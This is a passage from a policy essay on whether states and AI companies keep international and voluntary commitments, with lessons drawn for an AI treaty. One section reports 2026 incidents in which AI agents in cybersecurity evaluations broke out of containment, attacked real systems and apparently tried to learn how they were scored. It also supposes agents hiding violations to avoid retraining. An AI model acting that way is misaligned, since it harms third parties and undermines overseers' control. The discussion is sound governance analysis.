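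These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would get zero, even though some secrecy about security is sensible. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but they had not otherwise agreed to publish proof of compliance. The scores can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them had no models that produced either and passed automatically, much as states without poison gas counted as fully compliant in Morrow's data. The companies that did have such models still averaged 84%.

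The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, scored 74% on average, and the other ten companies scored 41%. Peer pressure may have helped, as it does among soldiers. But the members were also large developers with more staff to do the work and write about it, and some may already have been doing the work before the commitments. Wang and colleagues had no scores from that earlier period, so they couldn't tell whether any company had changed its behaviour.

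The White House had no system for checking on the companies and no penalty for those that did nothing. In Morrow's model, an army that disciplined its soldiers this way would deter none of them. A score of 53% is better than one might expect under those conditions, but it would be a poor basis for promising another government that American companies will comply with a treaty.

### The Seoul commitments and the European code

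The companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, said they would not develop or deploy a system if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks. The British government's page on the promise, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed 20 organisations by February 2025.

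The signers had also agreed to publish safety policies by that month. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such policies in 2025. Publishing a policy is easy because each company chooses its own limits and judges whether it has reached them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took weeks to publish a safety document on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was keeping.

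The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more pressure on companies. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the code sets out a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on signers and non-signers alike. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies over those duties in August 2026. The code also sets deadlines, such as five days for a developer to send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. That rule is much easier to check than a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". But developers send much of their evidence to the Commission in confidence, so outsiders can't score them the way Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments.

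### AI agents that acted without orders

A company may intend to obey the rules and still lose control of its agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

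*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

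Anthropic's models had accepted their operators' description of the situation, like the soldiers in Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard's account who let an authority decide what their actions mean. But models differ from soldiers in other ways. Developers can retrain or withdraw a model, but it would be unwise to rely on that threat to deter an agent, and an agent that did try to avoid retraining might hide its violations. Copies of a model also share training, so a single flaw can affect hundreds of agents at once.

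Developers have an advantage over armies because they can record everything an agent does, but somebody has to notice the problem in the records. The best protection may be to withhold the means of doing harm, which is what works for poison gas. For example, an agent with no route to the internet can't attack a company over it. In both sets of incidents, the developers had meant to keep their agents contained, so an agreement should require developers to test the barriers as well as the models.

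### When is a state responsible for an AI agent?

If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company, the Chinese government might well have wrongly suspected the US government of ordering the attack, and retaliated. The law on state responsibility deals with a similar problem for people. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules that courts often follow. A state is responsible for what its army and other official bodies do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. It is generally responsible for what private people do only if it directed or controlled their conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

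The second test is hard to meet. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom it had trained, armed and paid, because it had not controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. By the same reasoning, the United States would not be responsible for an attack by a private company's agents merely because it had encouraged the company to build them. But if an army's own agent attacked a foreign hospital, the army could hardly escape responsibility by saying that nobody had ordered the attack.

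A state can also be at fault for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the same court held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. A government might be similarly responsible if it knew a laboratory had lost control of its AI agents and didn't warn the likely victims.

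An AI agreement could remove much of the doubt about who is responsible by copying the 1907 Hague rule that a government answers for all acts of its armed forces. Each government would answer for every agent its agencies run, and for failing to supervise large private developers. Violations would then cost governments more, which would give them a stronger reason to pay for monitoring but also a reason to hide accidents. The agreement should therefore reduce the penalty for a government that reports an accident promptly.

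### Agents built to obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would generally follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that breached a designated treaty. The article builds on earlier proposals for AI that follows domestic law, and on developers' existing practice of training models to follow a written set of principles.

The main claimed benefit of AI agents that refuse unlawful instructions is that governments could make believable promises about what their agents will do. Rivals might then have less need to monitor how a government instructs its agents, which is monitoring that could expose military and commercial secrets. The agents could also refuse to exploit loopholes, and the same method might extend to export controls, human rights treaties and the laws of war.

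For this to work, an agent would have to understand the treaty, apply it to unfamiliar facts and keep refusing to violate it under pressure. It would also need a way to settle what the text means. The article considers using the ordinary rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or writing special rules into the AI treaty and creating a body to decide disputes. Either method would work better for a ban on launching nuclear weapons than for the rule against "excessive" civilian harm.

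The article argues that legal personhood for agents is unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. It argues that the scheme could work even if the law on responsibility stayed unclear, but would work better if states accepted responsibility for what their treaty-following agents do. The article covers only agents that states deploy and leaves private ones for later. This is a serious gap because the agents in the 2026 incidents belonged to companies.

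Even an agent that understood the treaty perfectly could be misled about the facts. Anthropic's models attacked real systems after their operators mistakenly told them the systems were simulated. A government could deliberately tell a treaty-following agent the same thing. It could also split an unlawful operation into small tasks that each looked harmless to the agent carrying it out.

A rival would also want proof of which agents the government was running. Inspectors might test a treaty-following agent and find that it refused every unlawful order, but the government could keep an unrestricted copy on another server. If a country ran a million agents and 99.9% of them followed the treaty, the remaining thousand would still outnumber the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Inspectors would need to confirm that the model they had tested was the one running in the data centres, and that there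 were no others. This might be less intrusive than reading every instruction, but it would still be a lot to ask of a military.

Treaty-following agents could help a government that intended to comply, even if its rivals never believed that it would. The agents would refuse an official's orders to violate the government's policy, much as a well-trained soldier should refuse an order to shoot a prisoner. But the government would first need better evidence than the incidents of 2026 provided that the agents' training works outside the laboratory.

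## Do the rules survive when states feel threatened?

Rules that governments accepted in peacetime often weaken when those governments feel threatened. Between 2024 and 2026, five European states that border Russia left treaties banning landmines or cluster munitions, and all five followed the exit procedures. In wars during those years, armed forces killed civilians on a huge scale while governments mostly kept insisting that they obeyed the law. An AI agreement could come under similar pressure within months of starting, because a rival's progress can quickly change what a government stands to lose.

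### The record in 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, counted 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that this was the highest number since 1946 and that conflicts between states rose from four to eight. Thirteen of the 65 passed 1,000 battle deaths, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026).

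Uppsala's researchers also count "one-sided violence", in which a government or armed group deliberately kills civilians. Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*, put these deaths at about 76,500 in 2025, more than five times the previous year's figure and the most since 1994, the year of the genocide in Rwanda. Conflicts involving governments caused about 153,000 battle deaths, and fighting between other groups about 14,500. The three categories total about 244,000 deaths, close to the 245,000 in Rustad's executive summary, although another summary of the same paper gives more than 255,000.

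The World Health Organization counted more than 1,600 attacks on health-care facilities in 2024, according to Global IHL Initiative's *Humanity in war*. Geneva Academy's *New IHL in Focus Report* says 329 aid workers were killed in 2025, down from 385 in 2024. The Academy's lawyers reviewed 23 conflicts from July 2024 to December 2025 and found widespread, often systematic war crimes. They concluded that humanitarian law was close to breaking point, though the threat to it was not yet existential.

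These figures show enormous suffering, but they are a poor measure of compliance because more wars produce more violations even if every army behaves as it did before. If 40 wars each involve 500 unlawful killings, the total is 20,000. With 65 such wars, it is 32,500. Morrow controlled for the intensity of each war, which annual totals don't account for.

A single campaign can also account for much of the total. Rustad attributes much of the one-sided violence to Sudan, particularly the massacre in El Fasher, which the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces captured in October 2025. That group has never ratified a treaty, so its crimes are weak evidence of whether governments are losing respect for the treaties they joined.

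Deliberately killing civilians is always illegal, so the count of one-sided violence comes closest to a count of violations. But it leaves out most civilians who die in bombardments. In 2024 the UN recorded more than 36,000 civilian deaths in 14 conflicts, while Uppsala's figure for deliberate killing that year was at most about 15,300. Some of the other deaths were surely unlawful, but we can't tell which from the totals.

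The fall in aid workers' deaths is equally hard to interpret. Fighters may have shown more restraint, or aid agencies may have pulled their staff out of the most dangerous places. The Geneva Academy avoids some of these problems by applying the law to particular events. But it set out to examine the most serious violations, so its review can't provide a compliance rate or show how much worse conduct is than twenty years ago.

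### Five states leave the landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or comes near them. A 2008 convention bans most cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Members of the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the 2008 convention had destroyed all of the nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions they had declared. The United States, Russia and China have never joined either treaty.

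Lithuania was the first state to leave the convention on cluster munitions, arguing that Russia was using them in Ukraine and that Lithuania might need them to defend itself. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine convention, because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Two weeks later Finland's government announced that it planned to leave too. All five governments said they would continue to obey the rest of humanitarian law.

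| State | Treaty it left | Date of notice | Date the exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Both treaties require a state to give six months' notice before withdrawing and to explain its reasons in full. If the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over.

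Voters and legislators did little to hold these governments to the ban. Finland's parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision, so the threat from Russia does not by itself explain why states withdrew. But Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, and Norway had long been one of the treaty's main champions.

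The withdrawals are evidence that the treaty had constrained these states, because a government that intended to ignore the ban would not have needed to spend six months leaving it. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines, so they also had to buy or make new ones, which would take longer than the notice period. But they had destroyed the old ones when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and giving up mines was a small sacrifice. They left after the promise became much harder to keep.

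Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under the convention, a withdrawal by a country at war does not take effect until the war ends. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 to start the withdrawal, but in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed its circumstances. Other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

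The objectors have the better legal argument. International law lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, and people who write a rule about leaving during a war have clearly foreseen war. Ukraine's resentment of the rule is still understandable, because Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. The 1907 Hague clause would have released Ukraine from its obligations, but modern treaties omit it, so a member can be bound while its invader is not.

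### Leaving, reinterpreting and cheating

A government that no longer wants to follow a rule can withdraw openly, claim that the rule permits what it wants to do, or break it in secret. Each choice affects the other members differently.

Open withdrawal from a treaty can lead other states to abandon agreements too, but it gives them time to respond. When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, Russia had six months to decide what to do. The day after the American exit took effect, Russia declared itself free of START II, a treaty that would have cut both sides' nuclear weapons.

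Reinterpretation is harder to answer because the government still claims to comply. In August 2002 a US Justice Department memo argued that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, after it leaked. If other governments had adopted the same definition, the torture convention would have banned far less with no change to its text. Ukraine's suspension could similarly weaken exit rules, since any member that is attacked could now cite it as a precedent.

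A secret breach hurts the members that follow the rule most, because they keep holding back while the violator gains. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Ukrainian forces had fired banned mines in and around Izium while Russia occupied the city. Ukraine promised to study the report. Exposing a breach can also hurt innocent members, because their rivals will wonder what other breaches remain hidden.

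A state that gives notice of withdrawal loses the head start it would get from a secret breach, because its rival starts preparing before the rule lapses. So if a government is going to stop complying, the other members should want it to leave openly. A treaty that makes leaving too difficult may encourage it to cheat instead.

### Wars that governments don't call wars

Governments can also try to avoid a rule by denying that the situation it covers exists. In *Wars of Law* (2018), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that states have almost stopped declaring war because the laws of war have grown so much. A declaration removes any doubt that those laws apply, so governments have more reason to avoid one as the laws become more demanding. She thinks formal peace treaties have declined for a similar reason, since signing one admits that there was a war. Fazal expects rebels who want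 their own state to respect the rules more, because they need other governments to recognise it.

When Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin avoided the word "war" and called the invasion a "special military operation". Russian courts punished people who called it a war. But the label made no legal difference. The 1949 Geneva Conventions were drafted with this kind of evasion in mind, and they apply to any armed conflict between members, even if one of them does not recognise a state of war.

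The decline in declarations has another explanation. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits states from using force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, so a government that declares war risks admitting to aggression. The Charter and the Geneva Conventions appeared within four years of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Fazal's argument is useful even if it doesn't explain the whole decline, because it identifies a drawback of adding rules, one that advocates of new treaties rarely consider.

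An AI agreement would invite the same evasion if its duties depended on what a government or company chose to call something. A developer could describe a training run as a series of experiments, or an escape by its agents as a test anomaly. The agreement should instead tie each duty to a fact that others can check, such as the compute used or whether an agent entered a computer system without permission.

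### Do 133 supporters make a difference?

Governments still make an effort to present their conduct as lawful. Just Security's *International Humanitarian Law (IHL)* collection includes experts' examination of the legal justifications Russia and Ukraine have both offered for attacking data centres. According to Dominican Republic Post's *More than 100 states pledge to uphold rules of war* (2026), the International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar denies this and says its forces were fighting an insurgency. Israel likewise rejects a UN investigation's finding that it committed war crimes in Lebanon, and says its targets were Hezbollah fighters.

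In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends itself by appealing to the rule's exceptions. This is a sensible test of whether a rule still exists, but much weaker evidence that the rule affects behaviour, because excuses are easy to make. An IPS article (2026) argues that violations are increasingly open and unpunished. An analysis on Security Risks warns that norms could remain legally valid but stop shaping what powerful states do. Settling whether the rules restrain states would require knowing how many attacks governments cancelled because their lawyers objected, and governments seldom publish that.

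The most visible recent support for humanitarian law came at a conference in Jordan on 7 December 2026. The ICRC's *Declaration on Preserving Humanity in War* (2026) was issued on behalf of the 133 states in an initiative that Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and the ICRC had started two years earlier. According to Xinhua's *High-level conference in Jordan adopts declaration on upholding laws of war* (2026), these states promised to review and adjust their support for warring parties based on how well those parties obey the law, consistently in all conflicts. They also promised to support independent investigations and to keep military AI under human control.

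Israel and Myanmar are absent from the list of 133 states, which the ICRC's president said represent over 80% of the world's population. AsiaOne's *More than 100 states sign declaration to uphold rules of war* (2026) notes that some other key states are missing too. Israel declined to attend the conference in Jordan because it thought politics would dictate the event, its foreign ministry told The Jerusalem Post (*Israel skips Jordan's conference on humanity in war*). The ICRC's *Communiqué on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2025) lists 27 governments, including China, France and the United Kingdom but not the United States, Russia or India. The initiative has grown a great deal since then.

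According to the ICRC's *Global Initiative on international humanitarian law*, a government could join simply by contacting an ICRC delegation, owed no money, and was not joining an effort to create a new convention or mechanism. As with the Paris Call, the number of supporters is therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

The promise to review support for warring parties could still matter, given the evidence that warring states kill fewer civilians when their allies and trading partners have ratified the relevant treaty. But many of the 133 governments had already made a similar promise by joining the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires members to refuse arms transfers where there is a clear risk of serious violations. Global Issues' *International Humanitarian Law is at Breaking Point* (2026) argues that strategic and political considerations too often override members' risk assessments.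 If a government stopped supplying an ally because of the declaration, that would be better evidence that the promise matters than the declaration itself.

The passage on military AI has the same weakness. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the weapons conference in Geneva less than three weeks earlier. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Many governments are evidently willing to endorse human control of weapons, but it is much harder for them to agree on a binding rule.

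### How should an AI agreement let governments leave?

Older treaties give their members very different ways out.

| Treaty | Notice required | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | One year | During a war, no exit until peace is made and protected people have gone home |
| Landmine and cluster munition conventions | Six months | No exit during an armed conflict |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The state must say which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |
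| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | The same |

A year's notice is reasonable for rules about prisoners, because a government rarely has an urgent need to mistreat them, but it would be far too long for a limit on AI training. Amodei's proposed wait between models is only 60 to 90 days, so a government that feared its rival was about to take a decisive lead would probably not wait a full year.

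Some simple algebra shows the trade-off. Let *n* be the notice period in months and *r* the number of months the other members would need to restart their own training. The government that leaves gets no head start if *n* is at least *r*. Waiting costs this government *w* a month, while breaking the limit in secret carries a probability *p* of exposure and a loss *L* if that happens. Leaving openly is then no more costly than cheating if *w* × *n* is no greater than *p* × *L*. The notice period therefore has to satisfy

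*r* ≤ *n* ≤ *pL* / *w*

Suppose restarting takes 2 months, a state loses 3 for each month it waits and 24 if its cheating is exposed, and the chance of exposure is 50%. Any notice period from 2 to 4 months will work. If a rival's breakthrough raises the loss from waiting to 10 a month, the upper limit falls to 1.2 months and no period works. Raising the chance of exposure to 90% brings the limit back to about 2.2 months, just above the 2-month minimum. The formula leaves out what a state would gain by cheating successfully and getting ahead, so the real upper limit is probably lower.

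Three months' notice looks like a sensible starting point for leaving a training limit, if members keep enough chips and staff ready to respond in that time. The limit and the inspections should stay in force until the exit takes effect. Other members could prepare for new training runs during those months but not begin them before then. The departing government should also have to explain which development alarmed it, since the others may be able to show that it is mistaken.

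The agreement should also prevent governments from counting notice from a cancelled withdrawal toward a later one. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring a government that cancels its notice to serve the full notice period if it decides to withdraw again.

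Banning withdrawal from an AI agreement during an emergency, as the landmine convention does during war, would probably backfire. The five European states left the convention while they were still at peace, when the rule could not stop them. Governments in an AI race would have the same reason to leave early, and they would also disagree about when the emergency had begun. Letting a member respond quickly and proportionately to a proven breach would be safer, because it could then protect itself without abandoning the whole agreement.

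States can set different withdrawal terms for different commitments. Finland and the other four states that left the mine ban remained bound by an older protocol that restricts how armies may use mines. Similarly, a government that withdrew from a limit on AI training could still have to test models and report incidents. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could require a full year's notice of withdrawal, because a government gains little safety by dropping the ban when a rival does.

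Frequent reviews could make some withdrawals unnecessary. A compute limit becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Members might therefore review the limit every six months, and meet within days if testers find a dangerous new ability. They would also need a quick way to change the limit. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member about six months later without new ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI, but they could agree in advance that their own negotiators may change the limit without a new treaty.

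Reviews also give governments regular opportunities to demand concessions. If the limit expired whenever a review failed, the member most eager to race could end it by refusing to agree. The old limit should therefore continue until members agree on a new one, and a government that can't accept this can withdraw with three months' notice.

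## Does inspection make weapons treaties work better?

Inspection probably helps, but nobody has measured by how much. Governments tend to accept inspectors where weapons are fairly easy to find and inspectors would see few other secrets, so the treaties with the best inspections may have been more likely to succeed even without them. Advanced AI looks harder to inspect than most weapons, although a limit on large training runs should be easier to check than a ban on military AI.

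### How little the Geneva Conventions inspect

Under the 1949 conventions, each side in a war should choose a neutral state, called a protecting power, to look after its interests and visit its captured soldiers. Both sides have to accept the choice, and they have done so in only about five wars since then.

ICRC delegates make most visits to detainees instead. In wars between states, they can speak to prisoners of war without witnesses, but in civil wars they can only offer to visit. They report confidentially to the detaining government. This gets them into prisons that would refuse a public investigator, but other governments and voters usually don't learn what the delegates found. Delegates saw abuse at Abu Ghraib in October 2003 and told the US-led coalition, but the public didn't find out until photographs appeared six months later.

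The first 1977 protocol provided for a fact-finding commission, which was set up in 1991. It can investigate without fresh consent only if both the accuser and the accused have accepted its authority in advance, and fewer than half of the protocol's members have. It got its first case in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to examine an explosion that had killed a paramedic on a monitoring patrol in eastern Ukraine. Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

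Switzerland and the ICRC then held four years of consultations and proposed something much milder, a regular meeting at which states would discuss general themes and report on their own compliance. Attendance would be voluntary, and there would be no inspectors. States failed to agree on it in December 2015, and further talks also failed.

Russia and other opponents feared that rivals would use the meetings to single them out, and governments fighting rebels at home did not want foreigners discussing those conflicts. These objections were partly self-serving, but the opponents also had little to gain from the meetings, because armies already learn about many of the enemy's violations from their own soldiers. By contrast, a government that gives up a weapon may need inspections to find out whether its rival has done the same.

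### Chemical weapons and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Members declare their weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations, watch the weapons being destroyed and make routine visits to civilian chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. The accused government can't refuse, though it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the accusation.

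In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons, which had once totalled more than 72,000 tonnes. This may be the best result any disarmament treaty has achieved, though it covers only the weapons that governments declared.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid threatened airstrikes (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Syrian air force nevertheless attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018.

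The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the first of these attacks and struck again with Britain and France after the second. Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation that had found Syria responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for gassing its own citizens.

From 2014 onwards, the OPCW could not confirm that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was accurate or complete, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors documents and access to sites. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Syria had declared 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. In August inspectors verified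 the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). These were the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

So the inspectors had been right that something was missing, but they couldn't find it without the government's help. No member ever demanded a challenge inspection in Syria, or anywhere else. If the inspectors find nothing, the member that demanded the inspection looks foolish and may face a demand in return. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use worldwide.

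### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans developing, making and keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian developer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

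Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheaters but would put American biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including through verification, but its December 2024 session ended without agreement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would work.

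### Would inspectors have stopped the Soviet programme?

Inspection may not explain all of the difference between the two treaties, because governments had other reasons to give up chemical weapons. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can fight through a gas attack, and the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the convention opened for signature. Selection, where states accept bans on weapons they already want to give up, affects the biological treaty too, since President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969.

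Chemical weapons are also easier to detect than biological ones. An army needs tonnes of them, along with filled shells or bombs, while a laboratory can regrow a biological stockpile from a small sample. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, so even an inspector who sees it may not know its purpose. These differences affect how easily a government can cheat and whether states agree to inspections at all.

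Counting violations doesn't solve the problem, because inspectors, like stricter human rights monitors, find more of them.

Iraq offers a somewhat better test, because UN inspectors searched for biological weapons there after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq hid most of its programme from them for four years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes the discovery to the chance defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law in August 1995. This slightly understates the inspectors' role, because they had already found that Iraq could not account for tonnes of imported bacterial growth medium, and in July Iraq had admitted making biological agents. Inspectors with similar powers might have exposed Biopreparat sooner, but the Soviet Union would hardly have let them in without a military defeat like Iraq's.

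### Does the nuclear treaty prevent proliferation?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that no country has built a bomb while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has left. But most members may never have wanted a bomb, so inspections may not explain this record.

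A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that the data do not separate these members from countries that joined under pressure and were then restrained by inspections. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) tries to overcome the problem by matching members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to ratify. Non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If those risks stayed constant for ten years, about 50% of non-members and about 11% of members would pursue a bomb.

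That difference is large, and Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse the result. But such a factor is easy to imagine, because governments that want a bomb have strong reasons to hide their intentions. Proliferation is also rare enough that reclassifying a handful of cases can change the findings. Still, the method doesn't automatically make treaties look effective, since Lupu's similar study of the torture convention found no significant benefit.

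Even if the estimate is right, it measures the effect of membership, not of inspection. Members also received help with civilian nuclear power, and many had an ally's protection. Iraq was a member, and before 1991 it secretly tried to build a bomb while IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material it had declared. The agency later gained broader powers to look for undeclared work, but only in countries that agreed to them.

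### Why inspection can be too revealing

A government could in principle prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, so fear of cheating doesn't fully explain why arms control is rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse such inspections because the inspectors would learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

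In their model, one state could arm in secret and a rival watches it. If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the first state keeps its promise when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, and the rival withdraws it if the effort succeeds or is detected. *G* is what the new weapons would be worth compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them.

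Suppose *λ* is 20%, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The rival then needs at least a 62.5% chance of detecting cheating. If its satellites and spies already provide that, the two sides can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, the first state has to let inspectors in. But suppose any inspection with more than a 50% chance of detecting cheating would reveal so much that the rival would do better to attack. Any inspection good enough for the rival would then put the first state in danger, so no deal is possible.

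The treaties of 1922 and 1930 that limited large warships fit this argument. Battleships took years to build, usually in full view, so governments could rely on spies and newspapers. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections. British ministers opposed inspections partly because they would reveal the weakness of Britain's defences, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

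Iraq's case ended much worse. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam's palaces and at the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

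A narrower inspection can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead gave inspectors limited access. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

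The British and Soviet evidence is fairly persuasive because much of it comes from internal discussions, where officials had less reason to invent a fear of spies. Other conditions matter too. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between rivals possible. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, two years before the missile treaty, so both explanations may apply to it.

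The model also assumes that the rival punishes any cheating it detects. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the United States is usually reluctant to do so because it wants to protect the arms control process. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. Better inspection would have made little difference during those five years.

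### Technologies that are hard to separate from civilian life

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that how badly transparency conflicts with security depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and if the technology is widespread, they will also see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

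They classified 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since 1970 (best prospects) | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles (modest prospects) |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology (modest prospects) | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953 (worst prospects) |

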